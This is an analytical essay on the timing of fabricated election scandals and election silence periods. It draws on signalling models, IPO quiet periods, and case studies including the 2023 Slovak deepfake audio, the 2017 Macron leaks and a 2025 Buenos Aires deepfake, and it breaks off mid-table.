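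Most of the fakes came out in the last three months before the election, while the real scandals were scattered across the whole term. The statistical test was weak because there were so few cases. Over the full term, the p-value was 0.114, so a difference this large would appear about one time in nine if real and fake scandals followed the same timing. Over the last 60 weeks, which contained ten scandals, the p-value was 0.003. The researchers got similar results when they treated two doubtful cases differently, but a finding based on ten scandals still depends heavily on how they classified each one.

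Holden, writing in The Conversation in 2020, gave two examples of late fakes. "Billygate" was the October 1980 claim that President Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence, and "Filegate" was the 1996 claim that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents. Neither depended on a forged recording, so the data are better evidence about doubtful accusations than about fabricated evidence. "Late" here means the last few months before an election, whereas a silence period covers the last few days. Since the United States has no silence period, these scandals cannot show what further effect a rule against answering would have.

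### Share offerings and quiet periods

A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a similar choice. Investors study its prospectus between the announcement of the offering and the start of trading. A company that knows its prospects are poor should prefer to keep this period short, even though doing so may make investors wary.

Gratton and colleagues tested this on US share offerings from 1983 to 2016, and called a company good if its shares beat the market after trading began. They had 529 companies with three years of results and 403 with five. In both samples the weaker companies tended to have shorter gaps, and the tests firmly rejected the hypothesis that good and bad companies had the same gaps. The model also makes the stricter prediction that the odds of a company being good rise steadily with the length of the gap. The five-year data were consistent with that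 (p = 0.361), but the three-year data were not (p below 0.001). They also could not tell whether weak companies were avoiding scrutiny or simply needed money sooner.

During much of this gap the company cannot freely answer its critics. The quiet period runs from the day a company files its registration statement until staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, declare it effective, according to the SEC's *Quiet Period*. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025), the Securities Act of 1933 forbids written offers of shares before the company has filed a prospectus with a price range, and the regulator may treat even a remark about the industry's growth as part of an offer. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) described the same limits as in force in June 2026. The exceptions include one for factual business information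 that a company regularly releases, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

The law review article *Quiet Period in a Noisy World* describes how journalists criticised the business model and accounting of Groupon, an online discount company, soon after it decided to sell shares. Quiet-period rules limited the company's reply. Cedergren notes, in a study of how these rules affect companies, that Facebook's executives answered critics of its advertising business in a round of interviews on the day its quiet period expired.

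Groupon's position resembles that of a candidate who cannot answer a late charge. But the rule is mainly meant to stop a company from promoting its own shares, and outsiders can still question the company's claims, whereas an election silence can prevent the person harmed by a false claim from replying. The offerings data cannot show how either restriction affects whether the truth comes out, because they measure how long investors had to check a company, not how freely it could reply. Comparing offerings before and after 2005, when the regulator loosened the rules, would come closer to showing that effect.

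### Adding a silence period to the model

Gratton and colleagues mention silence periods only in their closing remarks. In the 2016 draft they expected that voters would be best off with no silence period under a wide range of conditions, but they offered no proof. A year later they had dropped that sentence and wrote only that the model could help people evaluate such laws.

Their formulas can still be used to estimate the effect of a silence period, though they did not do this themselves. Suppose a silence period covers the last tenth of the campaign in the table, and people expose fakes half as fast during it. Releasing a fake becomes safer, so fakes appear in 31 of every 100 campaigns against a fit candidate instead of 28. Voters who understand this react less to late claims. A scandal released as the silence begins raises their belief that the candidate is unfit by an immediate 1.3 percentage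 points, compared with 2.6 points without the silence. These changes are modest, and a two-day silence should have a smaller effect, since a tenth of a 60-day campaign is six days. If people exposed fakes half as fast throughout the campaign, fakes would appear in 43 of every 100 such campaigns.

A silence period that stopped all checking would in effect move the deadline forward to the start of the silence. Someone could then publish a fake just before the silence began and face no scrutiny. Justice Black raised a similar objection in *Mills v. Alabama*.

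This inference leaves out the best argument for a silence period. In the model, every voter hears about a scandal as soon as the group publishes it, so stopping broadcasters from repeating a fake has no benefit. The presidential data also don't clearly support the link between slow scrutiny and more fakes. Nyhan found that fewer scandals emerged when other news crowded the agenda. Busy journalists should be slower to expose a fake, which ought to encourage fakes, but they also have less time to uncover scandals. Gratton and colleagues think the second effect was probably stronger.

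In a later model, a fake spreads gradually. *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation* (Brody, 2019) assumes that voters reason correctly from what they hear but do not know that anyone is feeding them disinformation. A fake released a time *d* before the election has an influence on election day of *g* × *d* × *e*^(−*kd*), where *g* is the rate at which it gains strength and *k* the rate at which fact-checking and other forces weaken it. The best time to release it is 1/*k* before the vote. In Brody's example of a one-year campaign, that is 73 days, and the fake raises the favoured candidate's chance of winning from about 47.3 to 52.8 per cent. So even a forger facing unsuspecting voters may do badly by waiting until the last day, because the fake needs time to spread.

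Brody did not consider silence periods, but his formula can represent both of their effects. When a fake is released at the best time, its influence is proportional to *g*/*k*, so a rule that slowed the spread of fakes and corrections by the same proportion would not change that influence. This is a rough guide, because Brody's speeds stay constant for the whole campaign and a silence period would change them only at the end.

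Related models suggest that a candidate loses less from being unable to reply during a silence period if they have stated their own message clearly before it begins. According to *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025), disinformation can under some conditions push voters away from the side that spreads it. *Mathematical Politics* (2025) gives one such condition, that voters also have a sufficiently clear source of information to compare it with. It therefore recommends that a party put more effort into stating its own message clearly than into countering the disinformation.

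### When voters ignore timing, or distrust a late truth

If voters ignore timing, a fake released late loses no credibility, and its maker has every reason to wait, provided the fake can still reach people. In the example with 200 scandals, such voters would trust a late scandal far too much.

A little evidence suggests that voters discount late scandals. In the 2016 draft, Gratton and colleagues compared presidents' approval ratings in the month before and the month after each scandal. Scandals in the middle of a term appeared to do more damage than those near the beginning or end. That fits the model, but the ratings were monthly, the scandals were few, and the pattern weakened when the researchers measured the change in other ways. Experiments on what people believe can test the idea more directly.

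*Waiting for Fake News* (2023) models a decision-maker who may postpone a risky choice in the hope of further news, knowing that a biased party might fake it. Voters cannot wait, so they must either act on a late claim or discount it, which does harm when the claim is true. In the example, voters who reason correctly still doubt 20 real scandals along with the 80 fakes.

A genuine video of Donald Trump talking crudely about women came out a month before the 2016 election. The recording was 11 years old, so people suspected that somebody had timed its release, but the *Washington Post* maintained that it had obtained the unedited video just hours before publishing it. People can time the release of true information strategically too. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026) examines this in a model where the sender controls only when the truth comes out.

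Part of the difficulty is that outsiders rarely know how long someone has had their evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models people who cannot prove when they obtained their evidence, so the audience has to average over the possible dates. A newspaper with a trustworthy record of when a document arrived could show that it had not held it back. But the record would not prove the document genuine, since a forger could have made it the night before it arrived.

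A true claim released late therefore needs checking even more than one released early. If a silence period keeps reporters from publishing what they have confirmed, a politician exposed by an authentic document can cite its timing to dismiss it as a dirty trick. French voters faced a version of this problem in 2017, when hackers leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign shortly before the silence period began. In Gratton and colleagues' model, slower scrutiny leaves people with real scandals to reveal worse off, because they lose the chance to show that a suspiciously timed claim is true.

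## The forged recording in Slovakia's 2023 election, hour by hour

At 12:05 on Thursday 28 September 2023, about twelve hours into Slovakia's silence period, the former justice minister Štefan Harabin forwarded a short video to his channel on the messaging app Telegram. It contained a fabricated conversation about how to rig Saturday's election. One voice sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N* who had reported for years on corruption around Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Fico's party, Smer, won the election.

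The timestamps contradict at least the strong form of commentators' frequent claim that nobody could answer the forgery in time. The official results make their other frequent claim, that it was the first deepfake to decide an election, very unlikely.

### What the voices said

The clip lasts two minutes and 13 seconds and shows still photographs of the two supposed speakers, with subtitles. The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, published an English translation in a case study produced with the German newspaper *taz*. The supposed Tódová mentions four polling stations in Bratislava and says the Prešov region is still being sorted out. The supposed Šimečka talks about votes from "the settlements", meaning poor Roma communities. She asks whether her payment will be disguised as a raffle prize and worries that people nearby may overhear. He tells her that they could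 talk about child pornography there and nobody would notice.

Tódová laughed when she first heard the recording. The sentences break off, the pauses fall in odd places, and the sound is poor. *Non-Military Security*, a March 2024 review by the Slovak think tank Adapt Institute, counted the clip among AI fabrications that people could recognise as fake on a casual listen. Yet friends told Tódová that university-educated colleagues had believed it and were sharing it, according to *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), an article by the Czech reporter Ondřej Kundra that The Dial published in translation. The poor sound may even have made the clip more convincing, since people expect a secret recording to be hard to make out, and the subtitles showed them what they were supposed to be hearing.

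Voters had already encountered other AI fakes in the campaign. Two days earlier, a clip had imitated Šimečka's voice saying that his party would raise beer prices by 70 to 100 per cent, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. When the second recording appeared, Šimečka took to X to call it "colossal, evident" nonsense and accuse his opponents of making "another fake video", ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reported.

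### Thursday 28 September

The fullest account of how the clip spread from Telegram to Facebook is *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* by Kőváry Sólymos (2023), a reporter at the Slovak newsroom Ján Kuciak Investigative Center. The International Press Institute's timeline adds the times, to the minute, at which the newspaper and the police responded. Polls were open from seven on Saturday morning until ten that night, according to *Informácie pre voliča* (2023), a notice from the village of Malé Zálužie to its voters.

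| Time on 28 September | What happened | Time until polls opened | Time until polls closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file | 44 h 56 min | 59 h 56 min |
| 12:05 | Harabin forwards it on Telegram | 42 h 55 min | 57 h 55 min |
| About 15:05 | Peter Marček posts it on Facebook | 39 h 55 min | 54 h 55 min |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link | 39 h 40 min | 54 h 40 min |
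| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work | 39 h 15 min | 54 h 15 min |
| 15:58 | *Denník N* posts that the video is a hoax | 39 h 2 min | 54 h 2 min |
| 16:41 | Police warn of manipulated recordings | 38 h 19 min | 53 h 19 min |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its finding | 33 h 9 min | 48 h 9 min |
| 22:47 | *Denník N* publishes a longer denial | 32 h 13 min | 47 h 13 min |

The time in the first row comes from Telegram's metadata. It dates only the video file, so someone may have made the audio earlier. Harabin forwarded the clip from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and no earlier source is known.

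The clip reached a much larger audience when Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on his two personal Facebook accounts. He wrote that he had no doubt the recording was real and that Progressive Slovakia was finished. His posts drew about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. By about four o'clock the clip was also spreading by email and on TikTok.

*Denník N* published the first correction, calling the video a hoax less than four hours after Harabin's post and within an hour of Marček's. Its own reporter had told the newspaper that the video was fake.

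AFP had to work from the recording itself, which took six hours. Robert Barca, who checks Slovak Facebook posts for the agency, heard about the clip from other specialists, not from Meta, Facebook's owner. He knew of no affordable and reliable tool for detecting AI-generated speech, so he consulted experts in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats, then listed the passages where the intonation and melody were unnatural. AFP acknowledged in its article that no tool could identify such material with certainty, so its finding was a reasoned judgement that people determined to believe the recording could still dispute.

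AFP published its rebuttal nine hours and 46 minutes after Harabin's post. People who voted as soon as the polls opened still had about three quarters of the time between the post and their vote to see it, and those who voted just before the polls closed had more than four fifths. Slovaks abroad had less time because their postal ballots had to arrive by noon on Friday, but most of them must have voted before the clip existed.

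Whoever released the clip did so nearly two days before polling stations opened, which gave it time to spread but gave others the same time to expose it. This timing fits the idea behind Brody's model, that a fake needs time to gain influence, better than the idea that a forger would wait until no reply is possible.

### Labels, removals and a gap in Meta's rules

Slovakia's media regulator concluded on its own that the recording was fake and asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block or label it. Kundra reported that TikTok acted first, early in the afternoon, and that Meta had begun to block posts by late evening. The TikTok time is hard to reconcile with two other reported times. Kundra also wrote that the regulator contacted the platforms after roughly three hours, which would be about 15:00 if he was counting from Harabin's post, and the International Press Institute reported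 that the clip reached TikTok at about 16:00.

Meta blocked some copies of the clip and left others up with a label that marked them as false and linked to AFP's article. Marček's post was still on his profile in November, with a label. Telegram left the clip up.

AFP's finding came almost seven hours after Marček's post. A label warns people who open a post after the fact-checkers have finished, so anyone who watched his post before then had to come across the correction some other way.

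Meta's rules made removal harder to justify. Schneier, in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, quotes a WIRED report that the company's manipulated-media policy covered only videos edited so that a person appears to say words they never said, and not fake audio. The clip circulated as a video file, but it showed still photographs and only the sound was forged. This policy was just one ground for removing posts, and AFP could still have the clip labelled through Meta's separate fact-checking programme. Earlier in the campaign, Meta had reportedly reviewed some AI-voiced videos and left them up because they carried a disclaimer and it regarded them as satire.

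In October the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, a unit of the interior ministry, called the platforms' response to its reports during the election "slow, ineffective and, above all, inadequate", according to Agence Europe's *DSA, Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* (2023). As an example, the centre said Meta had received 48 reports about one video and dealt with barely more than half of them. That video may not have been the Tódová clip.

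Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute and *taz* that the damage is done within hours while the reaction takes days. He was right about the removal of this clip, which was never complete, but denials were published within hours.

### Who answered, and who kept quiet

The common account of the case comes largely from WIRED's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023). That article reported that Šimečka and *Denník N* had denounced the clip immediately, and that the silence period made it "difficult to widely debunk". Later retellings often mentioned the silence period but left out the denials. WIRED's wording is defensible, because a correction can be published without reaching many people.

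Many people responded publicly. Besides Šimečka's post on X and the two from *Denník N*, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Matúš Kostolný, said that the clip used Tódová's voice "in made-up sentences". On Friday at 17:31 Slovak time, more than 13 hours before the polls opened, Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the supposed vote-buying conversation as an AI fake, citing the research group Reset. *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign* (Sybera, 2023), published on the morning or afternoon of the vote, reported that Šimečka had also answered a deepfake with a Facebook video of himself, though that deepfake may have been the clip about beer.

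Kundra's article contains the best evidence that the law held people back. He wrote that the silence kept the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the deepfake, and that the authorities could link it only to the chairman of an unnamed party. The police warning told people to beware of fake videos and recordings made with AI, which was so vague that someone who had just watched the clip might not have realised the police meant that one.

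Kundra's account is too sweeping about the media, since *Denník N* named both victims and called the clip a hoax the same afternoon. It is also doubtful about the government, since the newspaper's late-evening article included a statement from the interior ministry through Daniel Milo, the head of its hybrid threats centre. The police may have had another reason for caution, since AFP did not finish its check until five hours after they posted their warning. Still, Kundra spoke to the officials involved, and some of them may well have chosen weaker words because of the silence.

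The largest gap in the record is how television and radio covered the story. The law bound them more clearly than it bound news websites, and many voters who missed the denials online would have depended on them. But neither Kundra nor Kőváry Sólymos names a station that dropped the story or an editor who cited the law for doing so, so the claim that the silence period kept the correction off the air rests only on what the law prohibited.

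Some politicians were quiet for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the law. Fico did not comment on the clip, which damaged his rival without his help. On the same Thursday, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Sergei Naryshkin, accused the United States of manipulating the election in favour of Progressive Slovakia. The International Press Institute's timeline dates the Slovak foreign ministry's protest to Monday, after the vote. Its diplomats may have been observing the silence period or may have been slow to respond.

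The two men who did most to spread the clip shared it despite the silence period. Marček did not reply when Kőváry Sólymos asked him whether he saw a problem in sharing a fake at that time.

She also used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on public Facebook pages and groups, to compare sharing with debunking. Of 47 posts from the last week of September that mentioned Tódová or a wiretap, about 20 concerned the fake. Thirteen reshared it and eight debunked it. But most of the sharing happened on personal accounts, which CrowdTangle did not cover. Nobody has published a count of how many viewers also saw or heard a denial before voting, so it is not possible to work out how many were left with only the clip, or how many of those missed a denial because of the silence rule.

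### The votes it would have taken

The state election commission's official record, *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán* (2023), lists 681,017 votes for Smer and 533,136 for Progressive Slovakia, a gap of 147,881. Each voter who switches between the two parties changes the gap by two votes. To keep Šimečka from first place through switching alone, the clip would have had to move at least 73,941 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer.

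Barca counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 for one popular post on Instagram. Harabin's Telegram post had another 13,000. Some later accounts, including Kundra's, reported the Facebook figure as 100,000 people, but there were probably fewer viewers than views, since one person can watch a clip several times.

Even on the assumptions most favourable to a large effect, the recording had too few views to explain Smer's lead over Progressive Slovakia. If each of the 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram came from a different eligible voter, 57 per cent of those voters would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, which is possible only if most of the audience had been planning to vote for Šimečka.

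It is more realistic to assume that the audience resembled the electorate. Turnout was 68.5 per cent, and Progressive Slovakia would have needed about 20.5 per cent of the valid votes to draw level with Smer. At those rates, an audience of 130,000 eligible people would include roughly 18,000 Progressive Slovakia voters. If the clip had moved every one of them to Smer, it would have accounted for a quarter of the switches required. To account for all of them, it would have had to reach about 530,000 people and convert every Progressive Slovakia voter who heard it. Even 18,000 is probably too high, because the most successful posts came from pro-Kremlin politicians whose followers probably included few of the party's voters.

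This calculation leaves out closed groups, which Milo's centre could not see into, and he called what it did find "just the tip of the iceberg". People also forwarded the clip in private messages and in chain emails with a transcript attached, and others will have heard about it from someone who had watched it. Counting these people would raise the estimate of the audience, while excluding repeat views and views by people who could not vote or who watched after the polls had closed would lower it.

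The clip could also have affected turnout, by persuading some of Šimečka's supporters to stay at home or angering opponents into voting, as Hargaš believed the beer clip had done. Each voter gained or lost this way changes the gap by only one vote, so the clip would have had to change whether nearly 148,000 people voted to account for the whole gap through turnout alone.

Fico still needed coalition partners to govern. He formed a coalition with Hlas, a party that had split from his own, and the Slovak National Party, which together gave him 79 of the 150 seats. The Slovak National Party had cleared the 5 per cent threshold by only 18,600 votes. If slightly more than 18,600 of its voters had chosen other parties, it would have won no seats, and on a rough proportional count Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 between them, three short of a majority. A much smaller shift than 74,000 votes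 could therefore have changed the government.

Nothing suggests that the recording brought the Slovak National Party those votes, and a clip about Šimečka would be an unlikely way to win them. But ruling out any effect on who governed requires considering this margin as well as the larger one. Hlas's choice of coalition partners mattered more than either margin, because with its 27 seats it could also have formed a majority with Progressive Slovakia and two smaller parties.

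### The exit polls and the dispute over the effect

The count showed a clear win for Smer, "contrary to initial exit polls" (MIA's *Slovakia elections*, 2023), which had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. This difference points to an error in the polls, though it was much of the reason people believed the clip had swung the election. Exit polls record how people have just voted, so anyone the clip had persuaded to vote for Smer should have appeared in them as a Smer voter.

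In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) attribute the polling error to Fico's supporters, many of whom distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them. The director of Focus, one of the polling firms, later admitted the firm had made a mistake.

Polls taken before the clip appeared are a better baseline, and they do not show Šimečka ahead. Democracy Reporting International's *Parliamentary Elections in Slovakia and the Rule of Law* (2023), written before the vote, described the two parties as neck and neck with Smer in front. Smer's final lead of five percentage points was wider than that phrase suggests, so some voters may have moved late. The National Democratic Institute's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* offers an explanation that does not depend on the deepfake: Fico won over supporters of the far-right party Republika in the last moments of the campaign.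 Republika finished about 7,300 votes below the threshold. Kundra reported that 30 per cent of voters were still undecided a week before the clip began to circulate, so there was ample room for a late shift, whatever its cause.

De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the attention to one clip hid why Fico's platform appealed to so many Slovaks. Websites and social media accounts had promoted pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, after years of infighting that ended in its collapse. Many felt historical ties to Russia, worried about energy supplies or were tired of the war in Ukraine. 69 per cent thought refugees received preferential treatment.

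These conditions explain Smer's support well, but they are weaker evidence about the clip's effect, because a forgery can add votes to a party that was already popular for other reasons. De Nadal and Jančárik write that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation. This could have made the clip persuasive, or it could have meant that most people who believed the clip had given up on Šimečka long before. Telling which is true would require survey data on what individual voters heard and how they had planned to vote, and nobody appears to have collected any in those two days.

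The two researchers concede that nobody can measure reach properly once a clip moves into private messaging. They also doubt that findings of low exposure to misinformation in other rich countries apply to Slovakia, where trust in news is so low. They point out that politicians spread the clip while claiming to believe it. Much of its audience came through a former minister and a former member of parliament, and a warning that treats deepfakes as anonymous material from the internet would not cover this.

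They conclude that calling this the first election swung by deepfakes is "reductive". That is fair, and the arithmetic supports it. Kundra himself wrote that it was impossible to establish how much the fake had influenced the outcome, although the subtitle of the English version includes the claim that it "swung a recent national election".

### The search for the maker

Nobody has publicly identified who made the recording. Kőváry Sólymos found that Harabin had forwarded material from "Gabika Ha" 27 times since July 2021, including photographs suggesting that the account's owner had spent a day with him at a festival that September. Harabin told her he did not remember sharing the clip, and he hung up when she asked who owned the account. Identifying the owner might still not reveal who made the recording, because that person may only have passed it on from a closed group.

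Milo worked from the hypothesis that Russia was responsible. "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it," he told Kundra. The main evidence is that the clip's story matched Naryshkin's accusation and appeared on the same day. Milo acknowledged the similarity but told *Denník N* that he could not prove a connection.

The order of events does not settle the matter, partly because the sources disagree about it. Kundra placed Naryshkin's statement two hours after Harabin's post, but Kőváry Sólymos and the International Press Institute found that the Russian agency RIA Novosti had reported it earlier, at 11:43. If that was Moscow time, it was 10:43 in Slovakia, after the video file was created but before Harabin shared it. In that case, the forger could not have copied the statement from the agency's report. Coordination would explain the similarity between the recording and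 the statement, but so would coincidence, because Smer and Republika had been warning of a manipulated election throughout the campaign.

The motive is also unclear. The International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*, also by Kőváry Sólymos, suggests that the recording was meant both to discredit Tódová and to supply apparent proof of the Kremlin's story about a rigged vote. Tódová had been the most frequently attacked journalist in Slovakia in the months before the election. If she was the main target, the forger may have cared less about changing votes on Saturday than most commentators have assumed.

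Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and harm to her rights. On 9 January 2024, a prosecutor refused to open an investigation because, by Tódová's account, there was no recognisable crime. By early March, a prosecutor had decided the case should go ahead, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová*.

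## Other late fabrications, with and without a silence period

Slovakia's forged recording appeared both late in the campaign and during a silence period, so that case alone cannot separate the effect of late timing from the effect of the silence period. Fabrications in France, Argentina and the United States differ in how late they appeared and in what the law then allowed people to say. France had two in three days, both aimed at the same candidate. He had more than two days of open campaigning to reply to the first and four hours to reply to the second.

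### Two attacks on Emmanuel Macron

On Wednesday 3 May 2017, four days before the presidential run-off between Macron and Marine Le Pen, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted two forged documents. They suggested that Macron had a company on the Caribbean island of Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. Jeangène Vilmer's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* puts the post at 7pm, two hours before the last televised debate. The user proposed a hashtag, hoping the rumour would trend while people were watching. Shortly before 11pm, Le Pen told Macron on air that she hoped nobody would find he had an offshore account in the Bahamas.

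Macron was free to answer the rumour. His team denounced it the next morning, he rejected it on the radio, and researchers and news organisations soon proved the documents were fabricated. More than two weeks earlier, he had told television viewers that they would hear a story of this kind.

The second attack began at 7:59pm on Friday, when someone posted links to a large collection of files, mostly from the hacked email accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues. The links reached Twitter at 8:47pm, and WikiLeaks shared them at 9:31pm. The silence period started at midnight and lasted until the last polls closed at 8pm on Sunday. Jeangène Vilmer believes the hackers chose the hour so that Macron could not defend himself and the mainstream press could not analyse the files.

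Nothing in the original files was incriminating, and according to Jeangène Vilmer the hackers had altered some of them. One fake message, "don't forget to buy c. for the boss", implied that Macron used cocaine. The leak also misled people without forgery. One folder's name suggested new material on Macron, but the papers in it dated from 2002, when he was a 25-year-old student, and concerned a company and a businessman he had no connection with. Based on that folder, someone asked on Twitter whether Macron was arming the Islamic State group, and almost 2,000 accounts retweeted the question.

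Fortune (2017) reported that Macron's team issued a statement about a "massive" hack just before the campaign ended, so the first response came about four hours after the leak. On Saturday the national election commission asked the media and the public "to show responsibility and not to pass on this content". According to ECFR's *The Macron leak that wasn't*, it also warned that publishing the hacked documents could lead to prosecution.

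### Whether the silence helped Macron

The silence period may have limited the effect of the hacked emails. Few voters will read thousands of emails, so a leaker needs journalists to pick out the damaging parts and keep the story going. A silence period removes that help for the last two days. The victim cannot reply during that time, but also avoids questions about the leak. CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, credits the commission's appeal and some earlier preparations. Under one of these, a candidate who detected an intrusion could request an investigation, and the state's cybersecurity agency would publicly endorse the findings.

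People still discussed the leak on Twitter during the silence. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in 47,000 tweets within three and a half hours and in almost half a million within a day. An analysis on an LSE blog argued that Macron's opponents could push their case on Twitter while the established press could not report on the leak. Macron's opponents dominated the conversation on Friday night. By Saturday morning more of it was in French, and users who mocked the leak or linked it to Russia had gained ground, a change tracked by the researcher Ben Nimmo. Macron therefore had defenders during the silence, although he could not speak himself.

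The leak's failure has several other explanations. CSIS's *Successfully Countering Russian Electoral Interference* cites luck, the hackers' mistakes and the volume of dull material. It also points out that the late release left too little time for the information to spread, which would have been true without any silence rule. Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack* summarises Jeangène Vilmer's explanation, which combines preparation by the government and the campaign with mistakes by the leakers.

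The result cannot settle the question, because Macron was so far ahead. CCDCOE's *French presidential election leak (2017)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, reports that polls before the leak gave him 62 or 63 per cent and that he won with 66. He would have lost only if about 12 per cent of voters had turned against him. Instead he gained a few points, so any harm the leak did was outweighed by other late shifts towards him.

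The bank documents and the leak both failed, although Macron could reply freely to the first and barely at all to the second. The right to reply may still matter, because the leak contained little that needed a reply. If the emails had revealed a real crime, the same silence would have protected him until the polls closed. The French case is also weak evidence about short fake videos, which people can understand and pass on without a journalist's help.

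### Buenos Aires, May 2025

A fabricated video appeared on Saturday 17 May 2025, the day before Buenos Aires voted for its city legislature. It seemed to show former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party, PRO, was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking people to vote instead for Manuel Adorni, the spokesman of President Javier Milei. Hours later, a second video showed a fake Lospennato announcing her own withdrawal. The silence period was already in force on Friday, according to the newspaper El Cronista.

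The AI Incident Database's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025), a translated report from the newspaper La Nación, also describes a counterfeit La Nación article about the withdrawal and a counterfeit screenshot from its television channel. A voter who doubted the video and looked for confirmation could have found what looked like a newspaper report of the withdrawal.

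La Nación's report says the first video began to spread on Saturday afternoon, but Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* says it circulated that night. Macri posted his denial on X at 22:14, according to the time encoded in the post's web address. That was nearly ten hours before the polls opened at eight. At 22:57 his party's lawyers complained to the city's electoral tribunal.

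In *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), three judges of the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires ordered X to delete the posts within two hours of receiving the order. The last judge signed at 02:48, less than four hours after the complaint. They did not need experts to examine the video because the tribunal's own records showed that Lospennato had not withdrawn, and Macri had already publicly disowned the video.

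The judges based their order on their duty to protect the election and the voters' free and informed choice. They passed the complaint, which included an alleged breach of the silence period, to prosecutors. A tribunal with similar powers could therefore have made the same order in a place with no silence period.

The complainants' lawyers had to write the notice of the order and deliver it to X themselves. Even if X had received it the moment the last judge signed, the deadline would have been 04:48, about three hours before voting started. City prosecutors separately asked X's San Francisco offices to remove the Macri video immediately, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*. People shared the post widely before it carried a warning that it was false. It is unclear whether X met the tribunal's deadline.

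Politicians responded to the video publicly during the silence period. Lospennato and her campaign manager answered on X, as did a candidate from another party. On Sunday morning, during voting, Lospennato and Macri held a press conference, where Lospennato called the video an attack on "democracy as a whole", according to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*. Milei, after casting his own vote, called Macri a "whiner". He later said that the video was obviously a joke, according to Buenos Aires Times' *From 'Caputito' to 'Fat Dan'* (2025). That opinion column also traces the first post to an influencer close to Milei's strategist.

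Estimates of the audience differ widely. Opposition deputies put it at more than 14 million views in a bill they introduced after the election, *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, 2025). Lawand's *Inteligencia artificial y propaganda electoral digital* (2026) gives 500,000. The two figures may cover different posts or different moments. The larger is several times the city's population, so it must include repeat views and views by people who could not vote there.

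Adorni came first with about 30 per cent of the vote, ahead of the Peronist Leandro Santoro with about 27 per cent and Lospennato with about 16. Unlike in Slovakia, the forgery could arithmetically have decided first place. If about one in seven of the people who had meant to vote for Lospennato switched to Adorni because of it, they would account for his lead over Santoro. There is no evidence that so many did, and the deputies concede in their bill that nobody knows how many people changed their vote.

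The fact-checking organisation Chequeado (2025) reported that another, cruder fake video circulated hours before Argentina's national legislative election that October. It showed the candidate Jorge Taiana withdrawing, and his teeth changed shape from frame to frame. In the same month, a deepfake showed the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing.

### Two fakes in the United States

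On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters in the state received an automated phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. On Monday, the state's attorney general, John Formella, said that the voice appeared to be artificial, that voters should ignore the message, and that voting in the primary would not stop anyone from voting in November. The White House confirmed the same day that Biden had not recorded the call.

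The state later estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made. National news organisations covered the story throughout Monday, so far more people heard about the call from reports that it was fake than from the call itself. A broadcast silence would have prevented much of that coverage without stopping the calls, which went straight to people's phones. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate.

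The second case came on Thursday 31 October 2024, five days before the general election. A video on X showed a man who said he was a Haitian immigrant and was voting more than once in Georgia. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge of the state's elections, called it fake that evening. On Friday the FBI and two other federal agencies attributed the video to Russian influence actors.

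The video appeared five days before election day, but about four million Georgians, roughly three quarters of those who took part, voted early. Most of them had already voted when the video appeared, so it could not have influenced them. The people at risk were those who saw it on Thursday afternoon and voted on Friday, the last day of early voting. Their response window was about as short as that of Slovak or Argentine voters, even though no silence rule applied. Donald Trump won the state by about two percentage points.

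### The cases side by side

| Fabrication | Time before polls opened | Who could legally answer | First known denial | Known reach | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macron bank documents, 2017 | 85 hours | Everyone, for 53 hours | By the next morning | Raised in the final TV debate | Macron won with 66% |
| Macron leak, 2017 | 36 hours | Candidates and press, for 4 hours | About 4 hours | Almost 500,000 tweets in a day | Same election |
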